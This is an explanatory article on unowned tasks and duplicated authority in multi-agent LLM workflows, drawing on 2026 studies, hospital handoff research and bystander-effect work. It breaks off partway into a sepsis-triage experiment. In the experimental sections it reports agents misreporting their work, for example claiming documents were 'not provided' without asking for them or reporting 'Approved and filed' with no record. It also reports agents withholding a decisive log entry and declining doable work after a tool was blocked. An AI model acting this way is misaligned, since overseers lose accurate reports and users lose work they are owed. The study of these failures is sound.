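# Unowned tasks and duplicated authority when several AI agents share one workflow

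## How work, authority and answerability are divided among agents

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. On each turn, the model reads text, decides on a next step and uses a tool to carry it out, such as by editing a file, querying a database or sending a message. The result comes back as more text, and the loop repeats. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, the ordinary software that assembles the text, calls the tools and tracks state. A workflow is a set of linked tasks that together produce one result, such as a working program or a settled complaint. A single agent can carry out a whole workflow, but developers often divide it among several because the parts can then run at the same time and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

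Dividing work among agents brings two risks. A task may be assigned to no agent, so nobody does it. Two agents may also have access to the same resource at once, such as a file or a customer's account, so that one undoes or repeats the other's work. The first problem is familiar to office managers, and database engineers have worked on the second since the 1970s. Language-model agents add further difficulties because they take instructions in ordinary prose and can spend minutes reasoning between reading a record and acting on it.

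Developers commonly arrange agents under an orchestrator, in a chain of handoffs or as equal peers. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, divides the work, assigns the parts to workers and collects the results. In Magentic-One, a general-purpose research system, the orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that runs terminal commands. In a chain of handoffs, each agent finishes its stage and transfers the task to the next. Equal peers must settle among themselves who does what. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which teams of up to five agents worked on twenty programming subtasks. The researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand in one experiment and let the agents choose their own in the other. Real systems mix these patterns, and workers under one orchestrator may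 well share a folder as if they were peers.

In every arrangement, each agent sees only part of the workflow. A model works from its context, the text the harness gives it on that turn, and two agents have separate contexts even when they run on the same model. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare this to a network of computers with local memory and no common clock. An agent can learn what another is doing only by receiving a message or by looking at shared state, which is any file, record or setting that more than one agent can read or change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish private from shared state by who can alter it. An agent's context and reasoning are private. Shared state includes common folders and even the agent's own mailbox, since others write to it. The same paper also points out that a tool call typically takes milliseconds while the reasoning before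 it takes seconds or minutes, so the facts have plenty of time to change before the agent acts.

An agent whose instructions leave out a check cannot tell from those instructions whether another agent's instructions include it.

### Being bound, being able and having to answer

"Billing is responsible for refunds" can mean that billing must make sure refunds go out, that it has access to the payment system, or that it takes the blame when a refund goes wrong. In a small office, one person often has all three responsibilities, so the ambiguity does little harm. Among agents, the three are easily separated because they come from different sources. An agent's duties come from its written instructions, and its power to make changes comes from its tools and credentials. Who answers for the result depends on contracts, law and company policy, which the agent's configuration does not determine.

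The owner of a task is the one agent or person responsible for getting it done, even if others perform the steps. An orchestrator that sends a test run to a worker can still own the testing. Authority is the permission and technical ability to change a resource or settle a question. An agent can have the ability without the permission, as when its prompt forbids refunds but its tool list still includes the refund function. When looking for possible conflicts, it is prudent to count such an agent as able to issue refunds, because language models follow written instructions imperfectly. Yang and colleagues treat this imperfection as a design constraint.

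Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, and it belongs to people and organisations. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that a scientist running an experiment behaves more steadily, even before anything goes wrong, because they know their decisions can affect their own future. When an AI system makes a bad decision, the response takes place among the people and institutions that deployed it, rather than within the system. This argument about institutions is not backed by measurements, but it explains why naming an agent as "accountable" in a prompt does not provide anyone who can answer for a loss.

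*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally defines ownership as a relation between a human and an agent, and delegation as a permission that holds for a stated interval. For example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After the second time the permission lapses, but Alice is still accountable for the agent. "Owner" here means the person accountable for an agent, whereas the owner of a task may itself be an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning responsibility and authority along with the work, which brings in accountability for outcomes. That seems right as a norm, but it would overstate what existing systems do. According to the same paper, current methods rely on simple heuristics and tend to leave these matters out.

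Once the relations are separated, both faults can be found by counting agents. A workflow has a responsibility gap if a duty has no owner, meaning that no agent in the workflow is bound to carry it out. (Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed for harm already done, which is closer to an accountability gap.) A workflow has duplicated authority if two or more agents can change the same resource and nothing orders their actions.

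Many writers can safely share a resource if something orders their actions. *CoAgent* (2026) describes three methods in current use: running only one agent at a time, giving each agent a separate area to write in, and giving each a private copy and merging the copies at the end. None gives complete protection. In one *CoAgent* example, two agents write only in their own areas, but one sets up a test copy of a live service while the other is still repairing that service. The test copy then mirrors a version that no longer exists. Each area has only one writer, but the agent that made the copy acted on a stale read, a value that had changed since it looked. Counting the writers in each area finds conflicts between writers but can miss conflicts like this one, between a writer and a reader.

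The count is hard to do on a real system. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026), current orchestrators do not track which state the agents read and write, so someone has to reconstruct the list of writers from tools and credentials. Duties are even harder to count, because a duty that no agent has is missing from every agent's instructions. The list of duties has to come from another source, such as the company's policy or the law.

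### A refund with both faults

Suppose a shop handles refunds with an intake agent, a billing agent and a customer-message agent. Before the shop pays a refund, its policy requires someone to check for fraud by comparing the claim with the customer's earlier claims.

A customer writes in to return an $80 pair of headphones. The intake agent records the order number and the reason, marks the request "complete", and passes the case to the other two agents. The billing agent opens the order record, which shows $80 paid and nothing refunded, and starts to prepare the refund. Meanwhile, the impatient customer writes again. The customer-message agent also has the refund tool, because the shop wanted it to settle small complaints immediately. It reads the same record, which still shows no refund, and pays $80. A few seconds later the billing agent, relying on what it read earlier, also pays $80,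 so the customer receives $160 in total.

Nobody ran the fraud check. The intake agent is instructed to collect the facts of the request. The billing agent is instructed to pay complete requests, and it took "complete" to mean that the earlier stage had done everything necessary. The customer-message agent's instructions cover tone and speed.

| Duty or resource | Intake agent | Billing agent | Customer-message agent | Count | Finding |
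|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: record the request | owner | | | 1 owner | sound |
| Duty: check for fraud | | | | 0 owners | responsibility gap |
| Duty: issue the refund | | owner | | 1 owner | sound |
| Duty: inform the customer | | | owner | 1 owner | sound |
| Resource: case file | can write | | | 1 writer | sound |
| Resource: refunds on the order | | can write | can write | 2 uncoordinated writers | duplicated authority |
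| Resource: messages to the customer | | | can write | 1 writer | sound |

The shop paid the refund twice even though only one agent was responsible for issuing it. Assigning a task to one agent does not stop another agent with the same tool from doing it too. The double payment and the missed fraud check need separate fixes. Taking the refund tool away from the customer-message agent fixes only the first, and assigning the fraud check to the intake agent fixes only the second. The shop is answerable for the loss, though this would be less clear if an outside vendor ran one of the agents.

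The example is invented, but both faults occur together in experiments. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), coding agents each implemented part of a change to one program. Agents working in parallel made conflicting edits. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct joint design, because each left the merging to the other. Agents working one after another often overwrote the previous agent's lines, so taking turns was not enough to protect the work.

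In customer-service tests, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counted wrongful writes, meaning database changes made when the correct course was to change nothing. Moving from a single agent to several produced no detectable change in wrongful writes, but failures through inaction became more common. Wrongful writes include unneeded refunds but not double payments on valid claims, so the result has little bearing on the shop's $160. It does suggest that, for this kind of work, undone tasks deserve at least as much attention as wrongful ones.

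### What the Berkeley taxonomy counts

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,642 traces, each the full log of one run, from seven frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Their agent layouts range from an assembly line in MetaGPT to a star with one agent at the centre in AppWorld.

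Human experts read 150 of the traces and built the list of failure modes from them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, use the definitions to label traces at scale; its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. Most of the labels in the full collection therefore come from o1. Because of this, *EAIR* (2026), a later audit that used the same traces, did not treat the labels as ground truth.

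The latest version has fourteen modes in three categories.

| Category | Share of labels | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | step repetition 15.7%; unaware of termination conditions 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; loss of conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role specification 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | mismatch of reasoning and action 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; conversation reset 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
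| Task verification | 23.5% | incorrect verification 9.1%; no or incomplete verification 8.2%; premature termination 6.2% |

The three category shares add up to 100% because they are shares of all the failure labels assigned, and one run can receive several labels. The first row therefore doesn't mean that 44% of runs fail through bad design. The runs also date from 2025 or earlier, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

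None of the fourteen modes is by definition an ownership failure, but several can result from one. The missing fraud check would probably be labelled "no or incomplete verification". "Unaware of termination conditions" and "premature termination" can arise when no agent, or any agent, may declare the work finished. "Disobeying the role specification" covers an agent that behaves like another, and Cemri and colleagues give a clear example of this kind of misplaced authority. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, a subordinate agent ended a discussion with its superior before the two had dealt with all the constraints of the task. To fix this, the researchers let only the superior end the conversation.

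However, each of these labels also fits runs where ownership was clear. "No or incomplete verification" applies both when no agent had the job of checking and when a tester had it but did it badly. Only the first case is a responsibility gap. Similarly, the double refund might be labeled "step repetition", the same label a lone agent would get for running the same search twice.

Wang and colleagues argue that failure-mode labels record symptoms but not where the error entered. They had a language model read 95 failed runs in full, most of them from a different collection called Who&When, and trace each failure to its origin. By their count, eleven of the 95 began in what they call coordination state, which includes ownership, delegation and handoff records as well as messages and shared memory. Ten of those eleven entered at the start, in the phase that sets goals and permissions. This is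 about the closest thing to a measured rate of ownership faults, but it is rough because the category is broad and the sample is small.

MAST has even less on duplicated authority, and several later papers have credited it with figures it does not contain. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, cites it for the claim that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular agent framework. LangGraph is not among MAST's seven frameworks, and none of MAST's modes covers consistency errors. Yang and colleagues attribute MAST's inter-agent misalignment, at 36.9%, to stale reads. The percentage appears in an earlier version of MAST with about 210 traces, but the diagnosis is Yang and colleagues' own. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) combines the old percentage with the new count of 1,600 traces, describes them as production traces, and calls the category the largest. In the current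 version, the category is the second largest and the traces come from benchmark tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists "resource contention" under MAST's system design category, which has no such mode.

A month after *S-Bus*, Khan described MAST differently in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), writing that conflicts over shared state are largely absent from taxonomies like MAST because current benchmarks do not put several agents under pressure to use the same state at once. Their absence from MAST is therefore not evidence that deployed systems are free of them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents in MAST's systems share an orchestrator and a workspace, so MAST leaves out agents that work for different parties and keep private records.

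Two other taxonomies do not fill this gap, since neither was designed to tally which agent owned which duty. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures reported on GitHub and found that 63% of them fell into types with no MAST counterpart, though by its own account MAST draws finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed debates between agents by how the agents argued and came to agree.

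*EAIR*'s auditor, itself an AI agent, examined 100 MAST traces and reported a problem in 29. Across frameworks, one agent's doubt, error or unmet condition was repeatedly lost at a handoff, and the next agent treated the matter as an established fact or a finished step. In the case of the missing fraud check, the billing agent did the same when it took "complete" to mean "checked".

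## How a task ends up with no agent assigned to it

The shop's fraud check had no agent assigned to it even before the customer wrote in, because nobody had put it in any agent's instructions. A task can also lose its owner later. Someone has to include it when dividing the goal, pass it on with its terms unchanged, accept it, carry it out, and wait for the result before declaring the whole job done. The task can be dropped at any of these steps, even if every agent has followed its instructions.

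*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, an October 2026 paper by a team led from the software company Salesforce, records many such cases. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, called principals. Each agent ran in its own sealed container, with documents, tools and passwords that the others could not see, and no agent had everything it needed to do the job alone. Agents could find each other in a directory, send messages and wait for replies. One agent, the lead, filed the final result.

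The runs covered 488 scenarios in eight kinds of work. In the 224 legal scenarios, a lead agent compiled a document with help from specialists who held some of the source material. Other scenarios ranged from customer-service tickets to contract negotiations between a buyer and a seller with opposed interests. The agents were commercial products (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) running 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers compared what agents told one another with the container logs, and scored the final result separately. They sorted the failures into 20 modes: five about finding other agents and delegating to them, five about keeping records accurate and consistent, four about verification and six about conduct.

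### From the goal to the final report

An agent that divides up a goal can leave part of it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when users delegate to agents, lists plans that omit objectives as a type of planning failure. In the legal scenarios of *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, lead agents often left out the other agents altogether. Whether a lead contacted a specialist depended mostly on the wording of its assignment. A lead tended to ask for a specialist's documents if the assignment named them and otherwise tended to work with what it had, although the directory listed the same specialists in both cases. One lead, drafting a notice to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, had four specialists available and contacted none, on the grounds that they had "no role in this deliverable". In 46 runs, a Codex lead sent no messages and never mentioned the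 agents in its directory.

The researchers conclude that agents contact others only when the task directs them to, but one of their transcripts is an exception. A Codex lead noticed that documents were missing because its assignment mentioned eight attachments and its folder held four. It asked another agent for the rest, although the assignment had not said who held them.

A task in the plan can still lose its terms when one agent delegates it to another. The Salesforce-led team saw delegated tasks arrive without a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or a required approval. In one sales scenario, a coordinator asked a legal agent about a discount. The legal agent approved it on the condition that price protection last at most 12 months and renewal increases be capped at 7%. The coordinator never passed this decision to the agent that kept the customer database, so the final record lacked the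 terms.

This also happens inside a single organisation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments and gave them 300 tasks. Each agent could use only its own department's business systems, every task needed at least two departments, and the instructions gave the goal but not the division of work. Agents frequently failed to delegate a necessary step, delegated it with too little context, or delegated it before the material was ready. For example, the agent that maintained help articles might be told to publish one without receiving the text. This agent had the lowest pass rate of the operational roles, but it did considerably better on tasks that started with it than on tasks that reached it late in the chain.

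Sixty of these tasks were chains of stages, and failing one stage meant failing every later one. Forty of the chains required the agents to change business records, and the other twenty required them to rule on requests for approval. On the forty, the best overall model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the chains. The percentages fit a total of 120 stages, which means the 20 failed chains contained just 26 failed stages. At least 14 of those chains must therefore have failed only at the last stage, where a workflow sends notifications and closes records. Yu and colleagues found that agents also mishandled e-mail and calendar tools at this point, so the late failures include both tasks that no agent did and tasks that an agent did wrong.

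Even a complete message doesn't show that the receiver has taken on the task. In the Salesforce-led experiments, an agent could send a message and carry on without waiting for a reply. If it waited and the time ran out, it got a notice rather than an error. It could not tell whether the other agent was working, stuck or had never started. A receiver can also turn down work it is able to do. One agent with web access found its built-in browsing tool blocked, told the lead to try two other agents, and never attempted the same lookup from the command line, and the run scored zero. In another run, an agent in the same position used the command line and got the answer. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which analyses dialogues between agents solving puzzles, describes a less obvious version of this failure, in which every message makes sense by itself but neither agent asks the question that would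 have revealed the missing information.

A receiver that accepts the task may stall. *Babysitting AI Agents* has a category for agents that keep running or polling without making progress. In the simulated company, one model kept rereading the same policy documents without reaching a decision, sometimes until its context was full. The agent that delegated the work may not find out. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that sends another agent to the World Bank's website for growth figures. The site blocks automated visitors, and the orchestrator learns this only if the other agent reports it. Instructing agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

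A task can be lost as late as the moment the lead declares the work finished. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found that leads routinely filed their results before the agents they had contacted replied, and that this happened in a larger share of runs as teams grew. In an antitrust scenario, a lead waited four times, heard from one of its three specialists and filed. The run scored 0.95 out of 1, even though the specialist that held the key expert report finished its assessment after the filing, could no longer deliver it and saved it in its own folder.

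Some leads went further and reported material as missing without having asked for it. In another antitrust run, the lead listed the expert report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided", but it had not contacted the two specialists in its directory that had them. A sales coordinator marked a case as pending because four other agents "did not issue records", though it had never written to one of the four. A reader would probably blame the client or the other department, and could not tell an honest mistake from a lie without the logs.

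When two agents had to file matching records, nothing in the message system ensured that the records matched. In a security incident, the agent acting as commander withheld a decisive log entry from the forensics agent, and the two filed different causes. Both records passed the system's format checks. Other filings could not be traced to the instruction that authorised them. The agents that did file matching records had usually compared them first. For example, a buyer's agent sent its full terms to the seller's agent before filing, "so our two copies reconcile line by line".

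These findings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. AI agents tagged most of the traces and humans checked the consequential tags, but the researchers accept that the tagging may have missed failures. Each model ran in a harness suited to it, so the results cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's or give a failure rate for the model alone. Agents working for different principals also have some reason to stay silent. One lead reviewing an employee handbook declined to send confidential legal work to agents who had not asked for it, which is defensible for a lawyer. That reason is much weaker inside one company, where Yu and colleagues still found agents leaving out necessary delegations.

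### Keeping a list of duties and owners

In most of these cases, nobody kept a record of which duties were outstanding and who had accepted them. An ordinary program outside the agents can keep this record using the following procedure.

1. List the duties that the goal implies, drawing on the task, company policy and the law.
2. Subtract every duty that already has one named owner.
3. Give each remaining duty to a default owner, which can be a person.
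4. Require every owner to acknowledge its duty by restating it, including its conditions and what counts as done.
5. Set one deadline for the acknowledgement and another for the result.
6. If either deadline passes in silence, reassign the duty.

The program can treat the work as fully assigned only when every listed duty has an owner who has acknowledged it. It also needs a rule that no agent may declare the work complete until every listed duty has either a result or a recorded refusal that a person has accepted. This rule would have stopped the antitrust lead from filing while its specialists were still at work.

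In the refund workflow, the list comes from the shop's policy and has four tasks: record the request, check for fraud, issue the refund and inform the customer. The intake, billing and customer-message agents own all of these except the fraud check. The program sends the fraud check to the intake agent, which the shop made the default owner because it sees every case first.

The intake agent must now restate the duty. A good acknowledgement would state that the agent will compare this claim with the customer's earlier claims and report the result before billing pays. If the agent instead replies that it will confirm the order number, it has misunderstood, and the mistake is visible before any money moves. A simple program can reject an acknowledgement with a blank field, but a person or another model is needed to recognise a wrong one.

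Suppose the intake agent acknowledges the fraud check within the one-minute limit, then hangs while searching the claims database. After ten minutes the program gives the check to a clerk. The billing agent can release the $80 only if the check comes back clear, so it holds the money until the clerk answers. If the intake agent recovers and runs the check too, the shop has wasted one database search.

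Reassigning the refund itself would be riskier. The billing agent might only be slow, and if a clerk then pays as well, the customer gets $160 again. The program therefore has to take away the first owner's ability to perform a duty that changes something before handing that duty over. This is hard because a payment may already be on its way. The procedure also does not address the customer-message agent, which owns no refund duty but still has the refund tool.

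All this takes messages and time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successful runs in the simulated company often took many more steps than other models' runs because it checked records repeatedly and consulted other agents. When a duty takes seconds and forgetting it does little harm, the acknowledgement may take more effort than it saves. A shop could reasonably keep it for fraud checks and payments but skip it for thank-you notes.

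The procedure checks only the duties in *L*, so it misses any duty that the goal requires but nobody listed. In the shop example, the customer asked to return a pair of headphones, but no entry on the list requires anyone to confirm that the headphones came back. Even if every listed duty had an owner, an acknowledgement and a result on time, the shop could still refund $80 for headphones that the customer kept.

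The shop can make the list longer by going through past complaints and by asking each agent what relevant information it holds. Checking totals also helps, as when the lead expected eight documents and found four. Leaving the list entirely to a language model is risky because these models are known to omit objectives when planning. An agent may also acknowledge a duty without completing it. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no approval record in the place the agent named. The Salesforce-led team found no case of an agent going back to a source to check such a claim. The six-step procedure is a proposal. The experiments on agents bear on several of its steps, but none tested all six together.

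### What hospitals have learned from handing over patients

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and researchers have measured the effects of following a fixed procedure. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a definition of the handoff that covers the transfer of "authority and responsibility" as well as information. The best-studied procedure is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide to using I-PASS, the action list covers timelines and ownership, and in the synthesis the receiver asks questions and restates the key actions. These steps closely resemble naming an owner, setting a deadline and requiring an acknowledgement.

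The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of nine hospitals that train children's doctors. Each hospital measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors for six more. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and a role-playing session, senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback, and posters promoted the programme. Nurses searched the medical records for suspected errors, and two physicians classified each incident without knowing which period it came from.

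Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions (30%). Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if the programme was responsible. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the programme. But the study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the improvement. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

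An earlier study by the same group, on two wards of one hospital, found a larger drop, from 33.8 to 18.3 errors per 100 admissions. That study used an older checklist, according to the review by McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*. The group then took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. Starmer, Spector and colleagues, in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that harm from bad handoffs fell by 47% and that the share of handoffs with a good restatement by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%. The harm figures are uncertain because they come from junior doctors' estimates of how many patients had suffered from a problematic handoff. Landrigan (2024), in *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*, describes this way of estimating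 harm and puts the reduction for the same project at 42%.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Shahian's *I-PASS handover system* discusses a trial in six children's intensive-care units in Argentina, where handoffs improved but harm to patients did not fall. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* describes a trial in American intensive-care units where staff felt better prepared for their shifts, but length of stay, time on a ventilator and the need to reinsert breathing tubes did not improve. A German trial compared a handoff checklist on a tablet with a checklist of less relevant items across 1,038 intensive-care admissions. McCarthy and colleagues report no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions, though the doctors had received only brief instructions on using the tablets.

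Intensive care may be a hard place to show a benefit, since the patients are very ill and staff watch them closely. But a study in surgery had a similar result. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handoffs were still better 18 months after the programme began, with no significant change in readmissions.

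One randomised trial bears directly on whether a task gets passed on at all. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors using a structured procedure handed over more patients to the night physician, about 63 per 1,000 person-nights compared with 47. They also used more hospital resources, and the other measures of how they worked did not change significantly. PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), a summary of pooled results from many studies, reports that structured handoffs pass on more information but that omissions can persist.

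There is good evidence that a structured handoff conveys more information, and weaker evidence that it reduces harm to patients. McCarthy and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for I-PASS as moderate.

The parts of I-PASS that deal with ownership should carry over to agents, and they are easier to enforce in software. At the 32 hospitals, observers found all five elements in only 66% of spoken handoffs after 18 months of coaching. A program can reject every handoff that lacks an owner or a deadline. This check should be written in code rather than in a prompt, because a line in a prompt is about as strong as the brief instructions in the German trial, and *Lost in Delegation* found that adding one achieved little.

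Other features of the hospital studies limit the comparison. AHRQ notes that every study in its review treated the problem as one of communication, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens when nobody has the task. A ward patient usually has a doctor on duty who may spot a forgotten test on the next round, but an agent generally does nothing until a message or a program starts it. The studies also looked at shift changes within one unit, between doctors who do the same job. Passing a refund from intake to billing is more like moving a patient from the emergency room to a ward, where a new team takes over, and the AHRQ review excluded those transfers.

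A restatement is also less useful from a language model than from a doctor, because a model can paraphrase an instruction fluently and still not carry it out. It is most useful for revealing what the receiver lacks. In one of the Salesforce-led team's legal scenarios, a specialist began its reply by warning that it had only one document, then named five others it lacked. This told the lead which documents the answer did not draw on.

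## Why agents notice a problem and leave it to others

The shop's list of duties won't cover every problem. The returned headphones may never arrive, or the case file may show that the customer claimed for the same pair last month. The shop then depends on some agent to act on what it sees, even though its instructions don't mention the problem. Several agents reading the same file should catch more problems than one would, unless each leaves them to the others.

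In the 1960s, psychologists found that people are less likely to act on a problem when others could also act, and called this diffusion of responsibility. Recent experiments have found something similar in teams of language-model agents, though the cause may be different. People hesitate out of doubt or fear of embarrassment, while an agent may be doing only what it was instructed to do.

### The seizure experiment and what followed

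In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none of them had called the police. Many commentators blamed apathy. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed that the number of witnesses was part of the cause. A witness who knows that others are watching shares the responsibility and any blame with them. If the witness can't see the others, he or she can also assume that one of them has already called.

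To test this, they recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with other participants, whose voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. Early on, one of the voices mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and plead for help, and after 125 seconds the line went silent. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

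Of the students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the line went silent. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average delay across these three groups rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Many of the students who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do.

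The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With the rates above, this is 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. By the end of the seizure, the extra listeners would have almost exactly made up for each listener's greater reluctance, but the help would have come later. After 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and no chance from a group of five.

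The bystander effect is well supported in individuals. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) cites many studies with the same result. The Genovese story is less well supported. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to call for help.

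The bystander effect also varies with the situation. *The Psychologist* reports an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%, so the effect almost vanished in the case that looked more dangerous. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* reports a questionnaire in which lone witnesses were more willing to call the police or help the victim, but no more willing to confront the harasser or ask others for help.

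Footage of real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders. In 91% of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. Each person may still have been more reluctant to help in a crowd, since the footage shows whether anyone helped, not what each person would have done alone. Some bystanders were also friends of the people fighting, so they had more reason to get involved than strangers did.

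People in a street can also see whether anyone has acted, which the students on the intercom could not. Agents that work separately and report only to an orchestrator are more like the students.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which such reluctance is rational. Suppose the shop's three agents can all see that the customer has claimed for the same headphones before. An agent that raises the alarm loses an amount *c*. If at least one raises it, all three receive a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If none does, they all receive nothing. They choose at the same time, without talking. The reasoning for *N* players in the same position is as follows.

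1. A player who acts receives *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
2. A player who stays out receives *b* unless everyone else stays out too. If each player stays out with probability *q*, the other *N* − 1 all do so with probability *q*^(*N*−1). Staying out is therefore worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average.
3. If one choice were worth more, every player would take it. The players settle where the two are equal, *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).
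4. Nobody acts if all *N* players stay out. The chance of this is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, *c*/*b* is 0.2 and the results are these:

| Players | Chance that a given player stays out | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

A lone player always acts, because *b* is larger than *c*. As the group grows, each player becomes less likely to act, and this drop outweighs the effect of having more players, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20%. In the seizure experiment, each student was also less likely to act in a larger group, but the calculated chance that nobody would act by the end of the seizure stayed at about 15% for every group size.

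The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular player always acts and the rest never do. The problem then always gets solved, with the least total effort. But the game doesn't determine which player acts, so someone has to choose the volunteer beforehand.

The percentages are not reliable predictions for language-model agents, which may not meet the game's assumptions. It is unclear what *c* and *b* would be for an agent. Acting takes extra steps and may go against its instructions, but the agent does not lose money if the shop pays a false claim. The players know how many others face the same choice, whereas an agent may not know that any other agent has seen the problem. The game also assumes that everyone is free to act, but an agent may lack the necessary tool or permission.

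The formula also holds only if the players choose independently. Agents running on the same model with similar prompts may well all make the same choice. If ten agents each stayed out 84% of the time and always chose alike, there would be an 84% chance that none of them acted, compared with 17% if they chose independently. In the game, extra volunteers make only themselves worse off, but two agents that both correct a refund can pay it twice.

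### One manager and eight coders against a single agent

The fullest test on language-model agents is *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November and compared single agents with teams on the same programming assignments. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the assignment into eight modules and gave one to each coder. All nine agents shared a folder and could run commands, but the manager could not edit files and the coders could not message one another. The single agent was one coder with the whole assignment. The researchers ran this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

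One assignment was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested each program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

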